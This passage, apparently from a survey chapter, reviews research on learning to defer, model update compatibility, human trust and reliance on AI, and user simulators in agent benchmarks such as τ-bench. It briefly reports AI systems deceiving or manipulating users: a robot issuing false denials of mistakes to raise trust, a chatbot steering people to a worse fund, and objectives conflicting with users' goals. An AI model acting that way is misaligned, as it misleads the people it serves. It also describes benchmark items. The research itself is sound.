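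The third experiment by Hilgard and colleagues, which used simulated doctors, shows most clearly why the human model matters. A patient's risk depends on diabetes, heart disease and how long they waited before coming to hospital. Only the doctor knows the waiting time. A model trained for accuracy uses race and income as rough substitutes for it because they correlate with it in the simulated data. A doctor who then adjusts the model's prediction for the waiting time counts it twice.

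| Simulated doctor | With the model trained for accuracy | With the model trained on the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Never adds the waiting time | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Adds it less often if the model relies on race or income | 89.4% | 100% |
| Always adds it | 67.4% | 100% |

The accurate model was right 89 percent of the time on its own, so the doctor who always added the waiting time made the results much worse. Training on the stand-in can avoid this by leaving out race and income, so that the doctor's information makes up for the omission. The perfect scores depend on a task in which the doctor's information makes up for it exactly. Hilgard and colleagues also warn that a system optimised to produce particular decisions could pursue goals that conflict with the user's.

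### Updates and the errors users have learned

People who work with a system for long enough learn where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The model is 95 percent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may follow the wrong advice.

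An updated model's compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model was right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 85, but the new one gets 12 of those 80 wrong. It gets the other 68 right, so its compatibility score is 68/80, or 85 percent.

To test the effect on people, the researchers designed a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. A worker could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or use a perfect but slower method that earned nothing. The AI was right 80 percent of the time at first, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

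Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the update only removed errors (for example, the AI now failed on small blue squares but not on large ones), and their earnings improved. For others, it introduced errors in new places, and they did worse than they would have without the update because they had to learn the pattern of errors again. The researchers made the task impossible to solve without the AI or the slower method, which isolates the effect of knowing the AI's errors. A real doctor can also examine the patient, and might notice that the advice has changed.

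Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee compatibility. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for three tasks similar to those in the team utility study. The new models were better overall, but their compatibility with the old ones ranged from 40 to 76 percent. In the worst case, a new model that predicted deaths in hospital was wrong on 60 percent of the cases the old model had got right. Most commercial updates are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in data.

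The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the loss function:

loss(new model) + w × loss(new model), with the second term only where the old model was right

In effect, an example the old model got right counts 1 + w times. Training the new model to imitate the old one would also make it more compatible, but it would copy the old model's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The penalty applies to every case the old model got right, whether or not any user had learned to rely on it. That is the safe choice for a product with many users, since the developer can't track what each of them has learned.

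### Learning to defer

All of these methods leave the final decision to a person. If a hospital allows the system to answer some cases alone, as in the Finnish proposal for normal X-rays, developers can also train it to choose which ones. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. The quantity to make small is the average of

(1 − r) × (model's loss) + r × (person's loss)

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. For example, if the model is 70 percent sure of its diagnosis and radiologists get 85 percent of such images right, the model should defer. If they get only 60 percent right, it should answer, even though it is quite unsure.

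Rejection learning, an older approach, passes on any case the model is too uncertain about, regardless of who will receive it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as an improvement, because the system can adapt to the person's strengths and weaknesses. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral, and its best versions outperformed either the model or the decision-maker alone.

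Why not train the most accurate model first and add a deferral rule afterwards? Consider a hospital where half the X-rays are routine and half come from patients who have had surgery. The doctor is right on 80 percent of the routine images and 95 percent of the others. The developer can build only a fairly simple model, and has two options:

| Model | Routine | After surgery | Alone | With deferral |
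|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Specialist | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 95% |

Both models should answer the routine cases and leave the others to the doctor. If the more accurate model were chosen first, it would be the generalist, and no deferral rule could then raise the team's accuracy above 90 percent. Training the model and the rule together lets the model specialise in the cases it will answer. Like cost-sensitive training, joint training matters only when the model learns imperfectly.

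Joint training faces a technical obstacle, because counting right and wrong answers gives a training program no gradual slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the diagnoses and the option to defer, and the loss for each example is

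−log p(true diagnosis) − log p(defer), with the second term only if the person was right

Suppose a set of images shows pneumonia 70 percent of the time and doctors read them correctly 85 percent of the time. The average loss is lowest when the outputs for pneumonia, no pneumonia and deferral are in the ratio 0.70:0.30:0.85, or 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46 when scaled to add up to 1. Deferral has the highest value, so the system defers, which is the right decision. The loss is called consistent because, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the number of wrong decisions. It needs only a record of the person's decision in each training case.

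Relying on that record is also the weak point, because the method assumes that the person will stay as accurate as they were in the training data, whatever the time of day and whichever cases the system sends. Several papers from 2026 relax this assumption.

### Experts who tire, improve or leave

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy patients in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. A deferral rule based on their average performance would send them too few cases early on and too many later.

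Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule change over time. Their simpler version learns a separate rule for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. The network takes in the image and whether the expert's last known answer was right. In practice, the system can find out whether the expert was right only for cases that it deferred and somebody later checked.

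They first tested both versions on small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. The recurrent version raised the team's accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 percent for the first annotator, from 91.5 to 93.7 for the second, and from 93.9 to 94.8 for the third. The simpler version did about as well. Most of the gain came from learning when the expert usually gets worse. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although feedback was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

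The researchers then replayed 200 real answers from each of the three annotators. The gains were similar to those in the simulation, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the last was too small to distinguish from chance. Real answers are better evidence than simulated ones because people find some images harder than others. But the annotators gave these answers without any system choosing which images they saw.

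For chest X-rays, the expert was fully simulated. The researchers took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue and exaggerated it to make the differences between methods visible. They measured the chance that a patient with a given condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. The simpler time-aware version raised this chance from 0.792 to 0.837 for general cases and from 0.774 to 0.807 for emergency cases. The gains could be smaller with real radiologists, whose accuracy may vary less.

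In these simulations, the expert tires at the same rate however many cases the system defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes fatigue depend on the number of deferred cases, so deferring a case now can make the expert less accurate later. Suppose an expert is right 95 percent of the time on the first 20 deferred cases and 60 percent after that. The day has 40 easy cases, which the model gets right 90 percent of the time, followed by 20 hard ones, which it gets right half the time.

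| Deferral rule | Right decisions out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Assumes the expert is always 95% accurate | 43 |
| Compares the model with the expert's current accuracy | 49 |
| Saves the expert for the hard cases | 55 |

The second rule wastes the expert's best work on easy cases. Avoiding this requires planning ahead, so Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The system receives each image and the number of cases it has already deferred, and it gets a reward for each correct decision. A penalty keeps the share of deferred cases within a chosen range.

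They tested the method on four image datasets against four earlier deferral methods. It was generally the most accurate at every rate of deferral, and it also worked for simulated experts whose fatigue followed patterns it hadn't specifically trained on. In the largest test, the model alone was right 65 percent of the time. The experts started at 70 to 90 percent, improved as they warmed up, then fell to between 40 and 50 percent. A drop this large gives a method that tracks fatigue a lot of room to improve results. All the experts were simulated, with accuracy curves based on psychological research, and they made mistakes at random regardless of how hard the image was. They recovered only between sessions, so breaks within a session had no effect.

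*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while in use, as the experts available to it change. After each case, it receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, not on what the other experts would have said. Consulting an expert carries a penalty, so even a right answer from an expert has a penalty of 0.09, compared with 1 for a wrong answer.

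The system usually picks the highest-scoring available option, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more about it. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The guaranteed limit on the average excess per case therefore shrinks slowly, taking a thousand times as many cases to fall to a tenth.

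The main test used 100,000 news articles and three simulated experts, each of whom initially knew two of the four subject categories. The system learned to consult experts on subjects they knew, even as their knowledge and availability changed. But it chose at random half the time for the first 400 articles, and still did so about 3 percent of the time at the end. A random choice could be one of the system's own possible answers or an expert to consult. Random answers are harmless when sorting news, but a hospital couldn't let a system give random diagnoses in order to learn.

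### When the deferred cases change the person

A deferral rule can affect people through the mix of cases it sends them, even if they aren't tired. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung appeared in only 3 percent of the training images. When the methods deferred 10 percent of all cases, they passed on between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed lungs. This is expected, because a model is usually less confident about conditions that are rare in its training data.

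The researchers then created more extreme imbalances by removing most of one class from the training data. When the task was to classify photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, about 90 percent of the images that two of the methods sent to people came from the class that was rare in training. For the third method, the share was 67 percent.

To find out how such a stream affects judgement, they recruited people online and analysed the answers of 226 of them. Each person classified 150 galaxies that a deferral method had handed over to people. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, another saw 90 percent smooth ones, and the third saw 90 percent non-smooth ones. Nobody was told about the mix or whether their answers were right.

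| Group | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% |
| Half and half | 72% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% |

People were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when most of their images were non-smooth. This is the opposite of a well-known effect in airport security and cancer screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix, so after giving the same answer many times they began to doubt it and switched. In the two unbalanced groups, switches after a long run of identical answers were more often wrong. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so the explanation is tentative.

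This is the only one of the four 2026 papers that tested live participants. Its result conflicts with the basic deferral formula, which assumes that the person's loss on a case does not depend on the other cases they receive. In the terms used earlier, the deferral rule changes the person's state s, which changes their decisions.

It is less clear whether the effect is large in hospitals. If 3 percent of patients have a collapsed lung and the system defers 10 percent of all cases, including 46 percent of the collapsed lungs, about 14 percent of the deferred images show one, so the radiologist sees a more balanced mix than without the system. Radiologists also know that most conditions are rare, and may eventually find out whether they were right, unlike the people who classified the galaxies.

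Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. Developers could also defer a few cases that the model could answer itself. This would make the deferred cases more varied and, as Mou and colleagues point out, help the system detect when a tired expert has recovered. But every extra case takes up some of the effort that deferral is meant to save.

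## Modelling trust and reliance

Developers training a system that advises people need to predict when people will follow its advice. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people's trust in a system is only loosely linked to whether they rely on it, so a trust questionnaire may not be enough to predict reliance.

### Warranted trust and appropriate reliance

Much of this research follows *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, in defining trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour. In their account, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. The article's goal, as its subtitle states, is *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* rather than maximising trust.

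*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is the system's ability to do what people expect of it in a given setting. Trust is warranted if the person trusts the system because it is trustworthy. A doctor's trust in an accurate tool is unwarranted if the doctor trusts it because it comes from a famous company. Distrust can also be unwarranted, as when people reject a system that would have served them well.

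Reliance is easier to measure than trust. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user follows 76 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user follows, here 75 percent.

| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Underreliance | Overreliance | Right decisions |
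|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 5% | 75% | 81 |
| Sceptical | 64 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 20% | 15% | 81 |
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |

The credulous and sceptical users make the same number of mistakes, so which of them does better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the user then finds the right one.

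These scores count agreement as reliance. A doctor who had already spotted pneumonia can agree with a model's correct flag without relying on it. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance by recording people's answers before and after they see the model's advice.

### Attitudes that don't predict reliance

Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, recorded the investment decisions of more than 1,250 people before and after they received advice. According to a Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, participants first said whether they would prefer advice from a person or an AI. They then chose an investment, received advice from one of the two at random, and could change their choice, with real money at stake. Most preferred a human adviser, but the AI's advice changed their decisions as much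 as human advice did. People who distrusted AI preferred human advice more strongly, as HeadTopics' *ロンドン大学シティ研究：否定的感情を持つ人でもAI助言に影響* reports, but the AI's advice still influenced them.

Following both advisers equally makes sense if their advice is equally good, so equal influence isn't necessarily overreliance. The random assignment also removed people's usual choice of whether to ask AI for advice. Someone who dislikes AI might never ask, although Ракурс reports that young people dislike AI more than older people do but also use it more.

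Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found a similar gap among 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In one, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the other, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

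| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the experiment with the working drug, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability and their general attitude to AI. Neither rating significantly predicted their treatment choices.

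Those choices made the labels hard to disprove. The average physician gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 patients with the favourable label, leaving only 6 or 7 untreated for comparison. Still, the physicians could have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels.

The participants had no patient histories and no experience of the disease, so they had little basis for questioning the label. Vinas and colleagues accept that following it may have been sensible, since doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested. But they argue that the final ratings should have reflected 60 observed outcomes. An earlier version with members of the public gave similar results without saying the labels came from an AI, so the problem may be trust in labels generally.

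Advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. Some participants also had access to a language model's answers, which were almost always wrong because the researchers had picked the questions for that purpose.

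In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with AI declined 6 percent. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments added payments for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, while in the other studies people had to request it.

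| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The averages for the paid groups in Study 3 imply that people lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Payment made people a little more careful. They requested the AI's answer for 4.5 of the six questions when paid and 5.3 when unpaid. In Study 2, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 without AI and 76 with it.

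Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know these were trick questions, and someone who has had good experiences with AI might reasonably expect a right answer. Stronger models often got several of the six questions right. The experiments therefore show how people handle a confident wrong answer, but can't show how often AI makes people worse off. They also measured confidence in the answer rather than trust in the AI.

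*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments in which people rely too much on deficient AI systems, but also underuse beneficial ones because they find them opaque, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind them.

### Trust as a hidden state

If questionnaires predict reliance poorly, researchers can instead infer trust from what people do. A hidden-state model treats trust as an unobserved variable that changes after successes and failures and affects whether the person delegates the next task. The model uses these outcomes and choices to infer the person's probable level of trust, much as an assistant in an assistance game infers a goal.

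In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) built a model of trust from the choices of 16 people, who each handled 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, they could send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. On its own, the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time. After a failure, the robot displayed a short explanation, a long one that usually described a fix, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

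The model has two levels of trust, high and low. For a delivery to a single room, it estimates that people with high trust always send the robot, while people with low trust send it 51 percent of the time. For a delivery to several rooms, the figures are 91 and 46 percent. The table shows how each event changes trust.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
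| Robot fails, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot fails, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Robot fails, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person steers the robot | 14% | 0% |

Here is how the model follows one person through two single-room deliveries:

1. At the start, the probability of high trust is 0.06.
2. The person sends the robot. People with high trust are more likely to do this, so the probability rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51) = 0.11.
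3. The robot succeeds, which turns some low trust into high trust. The probability is now 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.21 = 0.30.
4. The person sends the robot again, and the probability rises to 0.45.
5. The robot fails and denies having made a mistake. The probability falls to 0.45 × 0.88 = 0.40. After a long explanation, it would have been 0.39.

The model then predicts that the person will send the robot on the next single-room delivery with a probability of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.51, or about 0.71.

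If the person had steered the robot on either delivery, the model would have given low trust a probability of 1, because it gives people with high trust no chance of steering. This certainty probably reflects the small sample. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, divided among four messages.

The model's estimates rose with the trust participants reported after each delivery. Attitude and behaviour may have matched better here than in the other experiments because people rated their trust in a particular robot just after the delivery, rather than their view of AI in general.

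High trust was not good for the participants, though. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it always earned 30. Since the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, delegating to it earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering earned. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 percent of the time for delegating to match steering. Under the experiment's scoring, which ignores the time that steering takes, distrust was warranted, and a message that restored trust tended to lower people's scores.

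### Raising trust or calibrating it

A robot that models trust as a hidden state can choose its actions by predicting how each one will affect the person's trust, their next choice and the result. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this approach in 2018 with a robot that helped people clear a table. Their planner maximised the team's long-term performance, and the results suggested that maximising trust wouldn't necessarily improve that performance.

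In the delivery model, those two objectives lead to very different robot behaviour. To maximise trust at the next delivery, the robot should give a denial when the probability of high trust is above about 42 percent, and a long explanation otherwise. The calculation doesn't account for whether the denial is true, though Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials. To maximise the participants' points, the robot should encourage people to steer it themselves.

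Training a system to increase trust rewards persuasion. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. An objective based on reliance alone would reward the harmful chatbot as well as the helpful one.

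Calibration is a better aim, but it requires knowing when the system is wrong. If the system could identify its wrong answers, it could usually correct or withhold them. At best it can indicate which kinds of answer are less reliable, and even this may not lead to better decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing the AI's confidence improved calibration but not performance.

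Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration by the reward that a team loses:

distance = reward from the best possible decisions − reward from the actual decisions

If each right decision scores one point, the credulous and sceptical users in the earlier example both have a distance of 19. The measure therefore doesn't show whether a team trusts too much or too little. When there are more than two possible answers, it also counts cases where everyone was wrong, so no choice of whom to trust would have helped.

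They also propose an indicator of whom the team should trust in each case. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option works best in which circumstances by trying options and observing the rewards. The bandit estimates the best answer from the details of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. The indicator then marks every opinion that matches this estimate as one to trust.

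On three datasets from earlier experiments, following the indicator would have increased rewards by 10 to 38 percent. The indicator hasn't been tested with live users, who might ignore it. It is in effect another adviser, so users would also have to work out when to trust it.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation might let users discover for themselves when a system is wrong. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can trust a model without understanding how it works, and quotes claims to the contrary from Google and an engineering journal, among others. Shen points out that patients come to trust their pacemakers and doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. In Shen's view, people mainly need to see how a model behaves, ideally by running it on cases they choose. Explanations can still help when there is little data or when nobody can specify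 exactly what the system should do, but then users also have to judge whether the explanation is reliable.

Miller argues that most studies can't show whether explanations help people trust models appropriately. Researchers show people an explanation, ask how much they trust the model and count any increase as a success, although a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust. Miller recommends using two models, one deliberately made worse, for instance by adding random noise. Participants learn about both models with the help of explanations, then choose one for each new task before seeing the model's answer, with something to lose if they choose badly. Better explanations should lead them to choose the better model more often.

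Evidence is mixed on whether explanations stop people from relying on a model's wrong answers. Buçinca's group pointed to research in which people followed wrong predictions despite explanations. But in 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance, depending on how much effort it takes to check the answer. These findings are compatible if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to check. For example, a heat map on a lung scan shows a radiologist where to look, whereas a plausible paragraph about why a cartoon turtle is green doesn't help someone who hasn't seen the film check the answer.

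### Trusting or checking

Some researchers define trust as the choice to check less, since checking takes effort. By this definition, the radiologists who rarely hovered over the blood-clot alerts trusted the tool more than those who did so often, whatever they might have said in a questionnaire.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, use this definition to study how users and AI companies adapt to each other over many rounds. A company can pay extra to make its system safe, or release an unsafe system and face a penalty. Users can always adopt the system, never adopt it, or check it every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. They can also begin by checking every round and relax after a run of good results. (A fifth strategy starts with constant checks but gives up after a run of bad results, checking only occasionally for improvement.)

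Suppose a safe system is worth 1 to the user in each of 100 rounds, an unsafe one is worth −1, and each check costs 0.2. Users who relax do so after five good rounds and then check 10 percent of the time. The paper's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| User's strategy | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Check every round | 0.80 | −0.21 |
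| Check, then relax | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

When all systems are safe, users who never check do best, so others have a reason to copy them. But if nobody checks, a company with an unsafe system keeps its customers and saves the cost of safety. Then only the penalty can deter it, and only if it is at least as large as the saving.

Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems in wide use, and safe systems in wide use. Safe systems prevail when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally. This supports policies that make checking easier, such as transparency rules. However, the model assumes that a check reveals whether a system is safe. The physicians in the drug experiments saw whether every patient recovered and still believed that a useless drug worked, so making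 checks easier may not be enough.

### Language models that rely on others

Language models face the same choice between trusting and checking when they work with people or other AI systems. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with unreliable partners. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help the partner or take over. The prompt stated all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at every step.

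They also selected 15 scenarios in which the best first decision gives a slightly worse immediate result but reveals something useful about the partner. The last column shows how often each model chose that decision.

| Model | Decisions correct | All three correct | Chose to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
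| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |

In one of these scenarios, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has a lower expected cost in the first round than relying on one adviser (1.837 compared with 1.860). But if the model reserves both, it learns only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which reduces the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku both reserved the two routes.

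Several models also tested their partners too often. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to start without testing a partner, Sonnet paid for a test in 29 and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Human users in the film experiments mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting answers they should have doubted.

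Sonnet had more trouble choosing the best decision than recognising when to change its decision. In 36 pairs of scenarios with different histories, it changed its decision exactly when it should have, but it made the best decision in both scenarios in only 86 percent of the pairs. For example, after a partner failed, it correctly switched to a stricter contract, but chose one that was stricter than the risk justified.

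Knowing exactly how reliable a partner was didn't solve this either. When Chu and Huang supplied the correct probabilities in 24 specialised scenarios, GPT-6 Luna fixed four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. All the scenarios came with explicit rules for how partners succeed or fail, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would judge a partner whose failure rate they hadn't been told.

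## Simulated users in training and testing

An assistant that learns from conversation needs far more of it than volunteers can supply. For *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 for each test conversation. At that price, 100,000 training conversations would cost a million dollars. Developers therefore often use a user simulator, a program that plays the user, much as they used simulated builders to train the Minecraft assistant. For conversation, the simulator is now usually a language model given a written description of a user and a goal. It can make the same request to every version of an assistant, and no one is harmed if a half-trained version gives bad advice.

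The simulator mainly writes the user's side of the conversation, and errors there change the problems the assistant has to solve. It may also judge the result, for example by filling in a satisfaction survey. Errors in that judgement change what counts as solving the problem.

### One episode of τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for customer service agents, which are language models that can use software tools as well as talk. The agent gets the company's rules and tools for reading and changing its database, while the user simulator gets a description of a customer.

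In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The description adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The episode then runs roughly like this:

1. The simulator asks for the return and the exchange. The agent sees this message but not the description behind it.
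2. The agent asks who the customer is and uses a tool to look up her order.
3. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent explains this and tells her that she would save $54.04 with the return or $41.64 with the exchange.
4. The simulator chooses the return. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the payment card.
5. The simulator sends a stop signal. A program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The agent scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

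Here a program does the judging, so the simulator only plays the customer. Because it can play the same customer repeatedly, Yao and colleagues could also measure how consistently a model solves the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task on all eight attempts was only about 25 percent.

The check has gaps. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the rules and still score 1. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version of the test, notes that τ-bench still contains some tasks that nobody can solve and others without a single right answer, even after revisions.

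### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 retail and airline tasks with real people as the customers. The 451 participants, all living in the United States, read the same descriptions and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three people did each task and then filled in a survey. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 simulators and compared behaviour on four dimensions:

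| Dimension | Example of a measure | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages with a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Names, numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

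People also wrote much shorter messages. They used three words or fewer in 29 percent of their messages, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three messages, while the person took eight.

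The researchers combined their measures into the User-Sim Index. For each behaviour, a simulator with rate M and people with rate H get a similarity score of

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Averaging the scores within each dimension gives D1 to D4. The index then adds two more parts:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

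ECE measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, with component scores of 45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with each other.

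The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8 percent of conversations.

### Why easy customers distort a test

Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to simulators that provide information early, stay patient and go along with the agent's mistakes. An invented example shows what this could do to a comparison between two agents:

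| | Customer gives all details at once | Agent has to draw them out | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Agent B | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

A simulator that always gives all the details would rank A first, but B would serve a mixed group of real customers better.

Early disclosure may not be the main cause. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulator, which moved the average score by 15.2 points over 375 tasks. The simulator broke its instructions in 24.4 percent of the successful episodes, mostly by giving information before the agent asked, but this had little effect on the score and mainly saved the agent about one tool call per successful episode. Some of the gap could also come from participants who misread a description or lost patience with a task that wasn't their own.

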